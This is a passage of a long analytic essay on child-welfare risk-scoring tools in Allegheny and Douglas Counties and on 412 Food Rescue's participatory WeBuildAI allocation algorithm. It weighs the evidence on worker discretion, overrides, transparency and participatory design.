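The findings led to a public dispute. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WHYY, reported that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation and that workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. County officials replied that workers could always override the tool and called the research "hypothetical". The county later published a list of what it considered inaccuracies in the story, along with a response from the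 researchers correcting the story's account of their work.

The comparison is useful because it estimates what the county would lose if it took away the workers' discretion, for instance to save money, even though the county was right that the tool never made the decisions alone. It does not show that the tool made the workers' own decisions fairer. According to GroupLens, the county had said that it did, based on a 2019 evaluation in which the gap between the workers' decisions for the two groups fell from 9 to 7 points. In the three analyses in the table, that gap fell by about two points, by less than one point and not at all.

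The rerun also reversed the result on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had counted a screen-in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new data, the tool alone was accurate for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%.

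Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. Investigations can lead to foster care, so the workers' decisions partly determined the outcomes the researchers used to judge them. The workers were also concerned with things the tool did not predict, such as whether a child was safe at that moment, so Stapleton and colleagues compare judging them by the tool's targets to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing".

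### Douglas County: scores that rarely changed a decision

Researchers in Allegheny had to infer from statistics how workers used the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of what workers said to each other in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had introduced a similar tool, which used 460 pieces of data to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and had agreed to film the meetings where teams discussed new referrals. The transcripts cover 41 meetings about 207 referrals. Teams had access to the score for only some of the referrals, because the filming was part of a randomised trial.

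A team reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score. If the score matched their decision, the workers said so and moved on, and the researchers saw no case where anyone questioned such a score. The workers found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were likely to enter foster care, but the workers discussed only the score.

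When the score differed from their own judgment, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some teams made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and stuck with 8. Workers argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past and to alcohol, and that it didn't account for custody arrangements or help that a family was already getting.

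Many of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the current report, so an injured child from a family with no history could get a low score. Even a child with a score as high as 20 had only a 35% chance of entering foster care. But workers sometimes misunderstood the tool, wrongly assuming that it used parents' criminal records. And because they looked for faults only when they disagreed with a score, they would have dismissed some good warnings along with the bad ones.

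Eiermann and colleagues found two cases where a high score led a team to increase its scrutiny. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because key information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a worker uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

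The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with so few referrals, the test could have missed one. Within its margin of error, the odds of a screen-in could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed later. The transcripts also don't show what happened to the children, so we can't tell from them whether the workers were right to stand by their decisions.

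In the wider trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), only randomly chosen teams had access to the score. Eiermann and colleagues report that these teams were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, describing an earlier version of the trial, report that discussions also became slightly shorter. But the trial could not establish whether children were safer, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county randomised teams by day instead of families. A family that came up repeatedly could therefore be discussed once without the score and once with it, which blurred the difference between the two groups.

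### A trial that followed the children

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in a larger trial, which ran in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Some of the same developers had built the tool, which also rated the likelihood of foster care from 1 to 20 and did not use the current allegation. The researchers randomised households, so that teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some families and not for others. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The teams didn't have to look at the score, but according to their notes, they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

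Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which cover children whether or not the county investigated their families. Among 4,681 children, those in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

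The result is promising, but the effect on the index only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but had not specified how they would combine them. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of abuse and neglect. Access to the score reduced the number of children in the worst-affected 1% by about 60%, but the researchers had not originally planned this analysis.

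Teams with the score investigated more children who suffered harm and fewer children in better health than teams without it. They investigated about the same share of families overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the benefit did not come from obeying the tool. The improvement was greatest in complex cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

The discussion notes suggest this was because teams that had a summary of the family's history paid more attention to the new allegation and to what had changed in the family. Their training had encouraged this focus. In one training example, the child had a long history, but teams were not supposed to investigate the family because the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

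A count of overrides would miss this kind of help. If a team sees a risk score of 17, asks what has changed since the last visit and screens out the referral because the dangerous person has moved away, the records show an override. But the score may have prompted the question that led to the right decision.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, both at finding children at risk and at limiting unequal treatment. For example, workers with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm. However, Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. And because the tool could not legally decide alone, the comparison with full automation relies on statistical modelling rather than the randomisation.

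### Why discretion had different effects

The same habit could explain why workers corrected the tool in Allegheny and ignored its scores in Douglas County. A worker who trusts her own reading of a case more than the score will follow that reading whether the score is right or wrong. Allegheny's workers had many chances to be right because the glitch was a clerical error and the correct information was in the files. In Douglas County, the workers' judgments differed from the scores mostly over how much a family's past should count. The files could not show which was right, and the researchers had no data on later outcomes with which to judge the decisions.

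The rules also differed. Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval and a documented reason to screen out a flagged referral, while a Douglas County team could note a high score and move on. The Allegheny rule probably increased the tool's influence, but it may also have made mistaken flags harder to overrule. Getting staff to take warnings seriously conflicts to some extent with getting them to reject false ones.

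When workers see the score may also affect how they respond to it. In Douglas County, the score arrived after the team had reached a provisional decision, so workers had to respond if the score contradicted it. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deciding, so it could still shape their discussion. In Allegheny, screeners formed a recommendation before seeing the score, but a supervisor saw it before making the final decision. Nobody has compared these arrangements within one agency, so this explanation remains a guess.

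Experience is another possible factor, and it matters for Allegheny's future. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* finds that less experienced screeners follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. The newer screeners may be making better use of a helpful tool. But the workers who were not misled by the glitch in 2016 and 2017 had learned to read the records without a score.

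Ten years later, the tool is still in use. The current edition of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as supporting both screeners and supervisors, and says that the county has helped other places decide whether to adopt a similar tool. A second version replaced the original in late 2018, dropping data on public assistance and adding birth records. The findings on the glitch and on racial disparities come from the first version, so they may not apply to the second. Staff turnover in this work is high, and a growing share of screeners have probably never done the job without a score. These screeners might be less likely to notice if the database began to return false zeros again.

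## What the hotline workers were not told, and what the designers did not learn

When the Allegheny tool displayed wrong scores in its first years, workers could check them against the county's records but not against the tool's reasoning, because the screen did not show it. About five years after the tool arrived, most workers still knew very little about how it produced a score. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits to the hotline office, where the researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers listened to 32 calls, watched two supervisors make 14 decisions, and asked the workers to think aloud as they decided.

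The workers remembered some basic training, years earlier, in how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled being told which facts the tool used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had withheld this information on purpose, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who knew the formula would enter data to get the score they wanted. But the county also published the variables and their weights on its website, so anyone determined to manipulate the score could have looked them up.

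### How workers studied the tool

Workers investigated the tool themselves. Like the teams in Douglas County, screeners made a game of guessing the score before they ran the tool. They sat close together and talked over surprising results, although the official procedure assigned each referral to one screener and one supervisor. Some also ran small experiments. To find out how much a relative's records mattered, a worker would run the tool without that person, then add the person back and run it again. These experiments were limited because the tool read its inputs from the saved referral, and changing those inputs made the referral less accurate.

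Their guesses were often close. Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' most common beliefs with the published model:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
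| Contact with public services raises the score | True of some records, such as those on substance abuse, but the model had not used welfare records since 2018 |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018 |

The belief about large families may have been more accurate in practice than the weights suggest. The screen shows the highest score of any child in the referral, so a family with more children has more chances of a high score.

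These beliefs affected decisions. Workers often overrode a high score if they thought repeated reports had caused it. That makes sense if the reports were baseless and had raised the score, but workers had to guess whether they had raised it. One screener admitted that they kept assuming a single factor was behind a score when it might have been something else. A worker who thinks the tool ignores the allegation may also count a serious allegation twice, by treating it as a reason to go above a score that already includes it.

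Another worker knew that the type of allegation affected the score and was careful not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, if that would raise it unfairly. The county had hoped to prevent this kind of behaviour by telling workers so little.

Workers could not explain some of the tool's results. One supervisor reran it with no apparent change to the inputs and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. The supervisor had no way to tell whether this was a software fault or a correct response to some change in the data. Such experiences led several workers to regard the tool as unreliable.

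### Pressure to agree with the score

Some workers also followed scores against their own judgment and approved investigations because they worried about overriding the tool too often. The county's analytics staff held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the flags for mandatory investigation. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they sensed that in some months they had exceeded it. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The caseworkers who carried out these investigations sometimes complained, and the supervisor could not easily explain the decision because caseworkers do not see the score.

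The pressure extended to scores that carried no flag. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendations, but then changed one from screen-out to screen-in while the researchers were observing. The score was high but below the mandatory threshold, and the screener explained, "I have to recommend it." Asking people how much a tool influences them is evidently an unreliable way to find out.

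Under rules introduced with the tool's second version in 2018, about a quarter of referrals defaulted to an investigation, and a supervisor who disagreed had to explain why in writing. The designers wanted this step to make people reflect and to collect feedback on bad scores. Workers found it tedious and rarely got a useful reply. Some said the replies only explained why the score was right, and a few had given up commenting. The workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. A manager who saw only a falling override rate might conclude that the tool had improved or that workers had come to trust it.

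The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it refines the model using "ongoing feedback from call screening staff". This could be true even if individual workers never learned what happened to their comments.

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an early evaluation commissioned by the county, shows how an organisation can mistake a warning about a tool for reluctance to use it. In 2017, 15 of 18 screeners said that scores seemed inaccurate at least occasionally. At the time, false zeros were distorting many scores. The evaluation recommended increasing "user buy-in" and suggested a target of 85% of screeners reporting that they always or almost always used the tool to inform their recommendations. Some screeners objected that the tool did not take account of a family's circumstances, so it is unclear how many of the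 complaints were about scores distorted by the glitch. But if the county had met the target then, workers would have relied more on a malfunctioning tool.

### Two meanings of risk

Screeners and supervisors mainly want to know whether a child is safe now, but the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years. A staff member had already told Hornby Zeller Associates that the two meanings of "risk" needed clarifying, because workers were used to the word meaning an imminent danger of serious harm.

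The designers chose the longer period to complement the workers' focus on the present. Some workers liked the idea but did not know how to apply it. If a child seems safe today and has a score of 17, a screener cannot tell from the score alone whether investigating now would help. Others thought that predictions about the next two years had no place in the decision. In 2018 a deputy director of the department described the screeners' focus on the immediate allegation as partly a problem of trust. But if workers disagree about what their job is, persuading them that the predictions are accurate will not resolve that disagreement.

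One screener also pointed out that only the agency can remove a child from home, so an investigation may make the predicted outcome more likely. In a 2019 report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool's developers addressed a similar concern by comparing scores with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The association was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89).

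As a check, the developers looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. They found no significant association for children overall, but for children who were not Black, the odds were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral. The score therefore seems to carry some information about harm, but part of its association with hospital visits may be unrelated to maltreatment.

The county's current website describes the score as the estimated likelihood of "harm within two years", but in the 2019 report the outcome being predicted is court-ordered placement outside the home. The shorter description is easier to understand, but it risks causing the confusion that staff had warned about.

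Despite all this, every supervisor and some of the screeners found the score helpful when they were unsure. One screener used it to check for personal bias, for example when a dirty house might be influencing their judgment more than any danger to the child. Workers mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range, as Eiermann and colleagues also found in Douglas County.

### Knowledge that had no way into the score

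Screeners talk to callers, so they learn things that the county's databases do not contain. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, in what workers called "retaliation reports". Each call adds to the family's history, which raises the score for the next one. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise the pattern, but the tool had no field for a caller's motives.

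The tool also did not account for how a person on the report was related to the child. One screener imagined a father who had not seen his 15-year-old since the boy was three, but whose records still counted. Another worried about a niece who was a good mother but had three children by three fathers, whose histories would all count if anyone reported her. In a real case, the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Missing information could also make a score too low. In one referral, the danger came from a visiting relative the tool had no information about, and workers screened in the family despite the low score.

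To use this knowledge, one screener proposed letting workers remove a factor from the calculation and see what score the family would get without it. This would have built the workers' improvised experiments into the tool.

The county did act on one of the workers' wishes. The first version of the tool ignored the current allegation, and in 2018 the second version added categories such as "Neglect" and "Caregiver Substance Abuse". Kawakami and colleagues describe this as a response to the workers, but the developers say they made the change because screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation and might have found a score that ignored it less credible.

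The same redesign dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, partly because custody disputes could produce high scores and staff found its high-scoring referrals less suitable for investigation. The developers were also concerned that it over-represented Black children, and it added nothing to the link with hospital injuries. So the designers had learned about retaliation reports, at least in part, within about two years of launch, but workers were still complaining about them years later because the remaining model still counted past reports.

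The new categories also had limits. "Parent/Child Conflict" can describe a dangerous home or a misunderstanding by a caller from another culture, and the tool gave screeners no way to specify which. Nobody can say how much the categories improved the predictions, because the redesign changed the data, the target and the statistical method at once. Several workers in the 2022 study did not know that the tool now used the allegation, or doubted that it made much difference. The county had made this change at the request of these workers or their predecessors, but had not made sure they knew about it.

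### Which interface ideas workers liked

*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports what 12 of the workers thought of ten ideas for improving the tool, which the researchers discussed with them during the same visits. Not every worker considered every idea. Control over what goes into the score, which a screener had suggested, was the clearest favourite, and all eight workers who considered it expected it to help. As safeguards, they wanted supervisors to see both the original and the adjusted score, and anyone who changed the score to have to explain why.

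The safeguards matter because removing a factor can affect a score the same way the false zeros did. A screener who deletes a father's record because he has no contact with the child may make the score more accurate, but if she is wrong about the contact, she has hidden a danger. Kawakami and colleagues also cite a study of caseworkers who altered the inputs to a different tool because they saw no other way to regain control over their decisions. An official way to adjust a score would at least leave a record of the change that somebody could check.

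Workers also liked explanations of why the tool disagreed with them. Six of eight wanted to see which factors the tool had and had not considered, and six of seven saw some value in a prompt about factors they might have missed. But they wanted details. Learning that this was a mother's fourth referral would not help much unless they could see whether the four referrals were about separate incidents or the same one.

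Most workers found a sketch that showed uncertainty in the conventional way, as a probability curve drawn over the score, unhelpful. Some would have read off the curve's peak and ignored the rest, and one expected to be more confused. They were more receptive to a warning that a case was unusual or lacked data. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who got a low score because the treatment records were in another county. A warning about missing records, unlike a wide probability curve, could have shown the screener what to look for.

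The group was split on showing similar past cases and their outcomes. Six of nine saw some value in it, partly as a way to justify decisions and make them more consistent. Others rejected the comparison itself. "I'm not dealing with your neighbor," said one supervisor, who saw no reason why another family's history should matter. That objection would also apply to the tool's predictions, which depend on what happened to other families with similar records.

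Four of six workers wanted feedback on their own past decisions, but some feared that managers would use it to monitor them. Workers also objected to a proposed measure that would count a decision to investigate as correct if the child later entered foster care. As one screener said, the point of investigating is to avoid that outcome. A supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days, since a child might enter care much later for reasons nobody could have foreseen, such as a parent's death.

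These were reactions to sketches and descriptions, not working software, and a popular feature can still make decisions worse. The researchers cite experiments in which explanations led people to accept wrong outputs they might otherwise have caught.

### Does exclusion from design explain the confusion?

Workers may have misunderstood the tool because they had no part in designing it. Two months after the launch, Hornby Zeller Associates asked screeners what would have prepared them better, and some said that intake staff should have tested the tool first, or at least had a say in its design.

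But limited training, a display that showed little more than a number, and the decision to withhold information could each have caused the same confusion. The county could have fixed all three without involving workers in the design.

The timing also counts against exclusion from the design process as the main cause. In the 2022 study, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. They probably joined after it was designed, so they could not have learned from helping to design it. Even if a hotline had let its staff build the tool, as one food charity did with its users, later recruits would still need training or a clearer display.

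The original staff got more training than the later interviews suggest. It covered how predictive models work and included practice cases, and 11 of 16 screeners said it had prepared them somewhat or very well. In the 2017 survey, 17 of 18 said they understood what the score predicted. On that evidence, people who had no part in the design understood the tool well enough at first, and the knowledge was lost later as staff left or forgot what they had learned.

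However, an experiment in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives reason to distrust such self-assessments. It tested how well people recruited online understood software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Such software involves trade-offs. If it classifies fewer harmless defendants as dangerous, for example, it will miss more of those who reoffend. One group answered questions without seeing any interface. The other two could adjust the software's settings and see how the errors changed, one group in a diagram and the other in plain text.

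| Group | Trade-off questions answered correctly | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No interface | 36.7% | 5.3 |
| Diagram | 55.8% | 5.5 |
| Text | 65.6% | 5.5 |

People with an interface understood the trade-offs much better, although they had not helped to design the software. Yet all three groups rated their own understanding about equally, so the fact that nearly all of Allegheny's screeners said they understood the score is weak evidence that they did.

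The experiment shows that people left out of design need not end up confused, but it does not show what caused the confusion in Allegheny. The comprehension result rests on only two questions, and the experiment compared its interface with no interface at all, whereas Allegheny's workers had a sparse one. Understanding how errors trade off is different from understanding why one family scored 17. A fuller display also does not help if people ignore it, as the Douglas County teams seem to have done with the percentages on their screen. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary participation, training and the display independently across similar offices, but Yu and colleagues varied only the display.

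Excluding workers from design better explains what the designers failed to learn. A clearer display could have shown a supervisor that repeated reports were driving a score, but it would not have shown the designers that many of those reports came from feuding parents, or changed what the tool predicted. Kawakami and colleagues cite workshops by Holten Møller and colleagues (2020) that brought together data scientists and caseworkers at a job placement service. The data scientists wanted to predict who would stay unemployed for a long time, while the caseworkers wanted a fundamentally different kind of help, which more training in reading the prediction would not have revealed.

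Better understanding does not produce agreement about goals either. When Yu and colleagues asked people to choose the version of the software that best fitted their values, 21.8% chose the one with the smallest disparity between groups, and 16.8% chose the one with the fewest errors overall. In the race data, cutting the disparity from 158 cases to 21 raised errors from 1,253 to 1,651. A good display can make that choice clearer, but somebody still has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it. The case for involving workers, and the families they investigate, is strongest for decisions like this.

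The county reported better results even though workers understood the tool poorly. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a comparison by Stanford researchers of the period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021. In the later period, staff were much more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and less likely to investigate low-risk ones, and fewer children were reported again within six months. The county had changed other policies too, and the later period included the pandemic, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. The shift towards high-risk families also does not show that workers had come to understand the score, because they would have made the same shift if they felt obliged to follow it.

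## A food charity that let its users build the allocation algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in the same city as the Allegheny hotline, let its staff and partners build its allocation algorithm, whereas the hotline's staff had little say in the design of their tool. When a shop or canteen calls with surplus food, an employee called a dispatcher picks a non-profit organisation that can use it, and the charity posts the delivery on an app for volunteer drivers. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

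The charity wanted software that would save dispatchers work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh fairness against distance. Donors are often in richer areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but does less for poor neighbourhoods. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put this question to 23 participants over a year: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The dispatchers were the end users, and the recipient organisations were the decision subjects.

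### From choices to a model

The researchers chose eight of the factors that people connected with the charity had mentioned most often in earlier interviews. Three describe the recipient's neighbourhood: its poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food. The others are travel time, the size of the organisation, the weeks since its last donation, its total donations over the past three months, and whether the food is a common type such as bread. Lee and colleagues left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have triggered prejudice about the people served. Participants therefore influenced the list only indirectly, but they decided how much each factor should count.

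In the first session, each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the donation. Software then estimated a set of weights, one per factor, that best explained the answers. A recipient's score is the sum of its factor values multiplied by these weights. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds a random error to each score. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of Lee's co-authors, gives each error a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 1, so

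P(participant picks *x* over *y*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *y*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the participant picks *x*. If *x* is half a point ahead, the chance is 69%, and at one point it is 84%. The software looks for the weights that make the participant's actual answers most likely.

In the second session, participants wrote a rule by assigning points to each factor, then tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. In the third session, the researchers labelled the two models X and Y, showed how well each predicted the participant's choices on 50 new pairs, and went through the cases that a model got wrong. Of the 15 participants who got this far, ten chose the model the software had learned and five chose their own rule.

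One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his rule even though it matched only 76% of his choices and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. A member of the charity's staff chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation seemed most important in practice. When she wrote a rule, she had favoured poor neighbourhoods, but the pairs reminded her of real deliveries and led her to put more weight on travel time.

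Her choice is open to question because the charity wanted an algorithm partly to stop making decisions for convenience. The model that best predicts what a dispatcher would do may also be the one that most closely reproduces her habits.

### How the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method in which an organisation in position *k* out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points. With three organisations, first place gets two points, second place gets one and last place gets none.

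Suppose a shop has spare bread that could go to a shelter nearby, an after-school club a little further away or a food pantry in a distant, poor neighbourhood. The dispatcher's model ranks them by distance, while the models of a pantry worker and a volunteer both put need first.

| | Shelter | After-school club | Food pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry worker's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
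| Volunteer's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal votes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with votes of 46, 24 and 19 | 92 | 89 | 86 |

With equal votes, the food pantry wins. But all participants except one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors thought donors should have little say, since their involvement ends once the food leaves their doors. If the three people in the example carry the votes of their whole groups, the shelter wins instead.

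In the real system, Lee and colleagues split each group's votes evenly among its members, so one staff member had about 15 votes and one donor about two. The division of votes therefore mattered as much as the models, and the participants had a say in both.

The models sometimes mispredict what their owners would choose. According to Procaccia, such errors are unlikely to swap two organisations in the final ranking if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. In the example, the weighted scores are close, so one wrong ranking could change the winner.

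The software shows the dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with each one's score, the factors on which it stands out and its average rank in each group, and the dispatcher decides where to send the food. Almost all participants approved of leaving the decision to the dispatcher. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know who loves peaches and bakes peach pies. Others hoped that the list would curb favouritism among dispatchers. The ranking cannot show whether a dispatcher who overrides it is using local knowledge or favouring a friend.

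### The algorithm against past decisions

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
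| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did and sent more of it to poor areas, over slightly shorter distances. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same amount and 100 means that one gets everything, the dispatchers' allocations scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42.

However, picking recipients at random scored 32, so much of the gain in equality may come from not relying on a busy dispatcher's memory. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' weights had an effect, because random choice would have roughly matched the poverty rates of the area's organisations as a whole, as the dispatchers' decisions did. Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm only with past decisions and random choice, and not with a rule that the staff or a programmer had written alone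 using the same eight factors, so the comparison cannot show that it took 23 people to achieve this shift.

The simulation was also easier than the dispatchers' job. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not take the type of food, but it did not check whether the others would have answered the phone or had fridge space that day.

### What participants and staff learned

None of the participants had a background in programming. Several said afterwards that they better understood what an algorithm was and could do. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions came to trust it "wholeheartedly". A staff member had thought building one sounded "horrible" until she saw it broken into steps. A donor said he would now judge other algorithms by who had made them and how.

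These statements come from interviews with the people who built the system. The study did not test comprehension and had no comparison group, and Yu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt such self-reports.

The evidence that participants learned about their own judgment is stronger because it goes beyond how they felt. One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some pairs and large ones in others, noticed this when writing a rule, and decided that size should not count. The staff shared a mission but had been applying different criteria. Their models showed that some preferred medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and that they disagreed about how much poverty, income and food access should count.

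The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned that the volunteers' models varied and that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member suspected that complaints had misled her: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care."

Taking part made eight participants more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the charity less because she had seen that the staff's models gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had built it together. Her reaction may be the study's best evidence that participants understood the models, since she drew a correct and unwelcome conclusion from them.

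### Consultation, unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

Critics of participatory design doubt that it gives participants much power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make its product look fair. They point to development agencies that used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and to cities that require workshops before approving a building project, where the experts can hold the workshop and ignore what they hear.

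For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers to measure how much power participants usually get. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for instance its inputs or decision thresholds. Only three involved community members from beginning to end. None let participants rule out AI as a solution, though this is partly because of how the sample was chosen, since a project that ended with a decision not to use AI is unlikely to have been described as an AI project.

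By this standard, the food charity's participants had unusual influence. They set the weights and helped decide whose votes should count for more. But the charity had already decided it wanted an allocation algorithm, and the participants were there to say how it should work.

They were also an unrepresentative group. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave details had a university degree. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about its deliveries to judge the effects on everyone else. Workers at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Delgado and colleagues found such stand-ins in many projects and doubt that they can speak reliably for others. A pantry worker may know clients' needs well but also has to consider the needs of the pantry. Lee and colleagues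 planned to recruit clients and members of minorities in a later version.

Another objection to models that vote in a person's place is that they record what the person thought at the time, and opinions change, sometimes because of the exercise itself. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that it was like "trying to hit a moving target". Participants at the charity could retrain their models between sessions, and Lee and colleagues considered letting people update them at any time, which would answer the objection only if people kept their models up to date.

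Sloane and colleagues also point out that participation is work, which people often do unpaid and without knowing it, as when drivers' phones supply the data for traffic predictions. They want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who contribute. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, or roughly $45 for the four main sessions. Eight of the 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. A year-long process favours people with stable lives, who are the people a food charity has the least reason to worry about.

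Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest forms of participation. One, who worked in industry, admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing and that participants had their own lives and could not come to the office for every decision. That is a fair point about a charity that places a hundred donations a day. A model that votes on a participant's behalf at least gives her some influence over where each donation goes.

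Delgado and colleagues reply that a little participation can be worse than none if it replaces something more substantial or reinforces the power of those who already have it. They ask developers to say in advance which decisions participants will influence and how much, but they don't want every project to hand over control. Lee and colleagues also accept that an organisation can design an algorithm alone when everyone agrees on the goal, such as the shortest drive. They think participation is worth the effort when people have to trust the result and nobody has settled how to balance the goals.

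The worry about legitimacy is harder to answer. *Which Humans?* (2025) argues that participatory approaches help anticipate harm and make people more willing to accept a technology. But acceptance is an advantage only if the tool deserves it, and participants may have no way to tell whether it does. The volunteer who trusted the charity less could judge for herself because the researchers had shown her everyone's models, which their method did not require.

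### What the charity went on to use

The voting system seems never to have gone into daily use. Lee and colleagues described deployment as their next step, but in a lecture seven years later, Procaccia still reported the system's performance only on the historical donations.

The charity instead adopted a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a July 2024 article from Food Rescue Hero, the software platform on which 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations run their deliveries, traces the tool to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. The software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are close to the donor or have not received anything for a while. The dispatcher still decides where the food goes. The article does not mention votes or models of individual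 participants.

The tool ranks mainly by distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in 2019. The other groups had given most of the factors, including poverty and food access, roughly equal weight. Food Rescue Hero says it leaves out data on food insecurity because some of the areas it serves do not measure it consistently. The result is still closer to what the staff wanted than to what the volunteers and recipients wanted.

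Sloane and colleagues had predicted something like this, arguing that participation early in a product's life loses its effect as the product spreads to places where nobody took part. In 2023 the platform distributed food to almost 3,000 organisations, and the preferences of 23 people in Pittsburgh were not clearly a suitable basis for ranking them all.

The tool may still have made distribution fairer. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge writes for Food Rescue Hero that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the launch. But sites chosen for their unusually low counts would tend to recover somewhat anyway, and doubling may mean going from one delivery to two. Ridge gives no figures for comparable sites without the tool.

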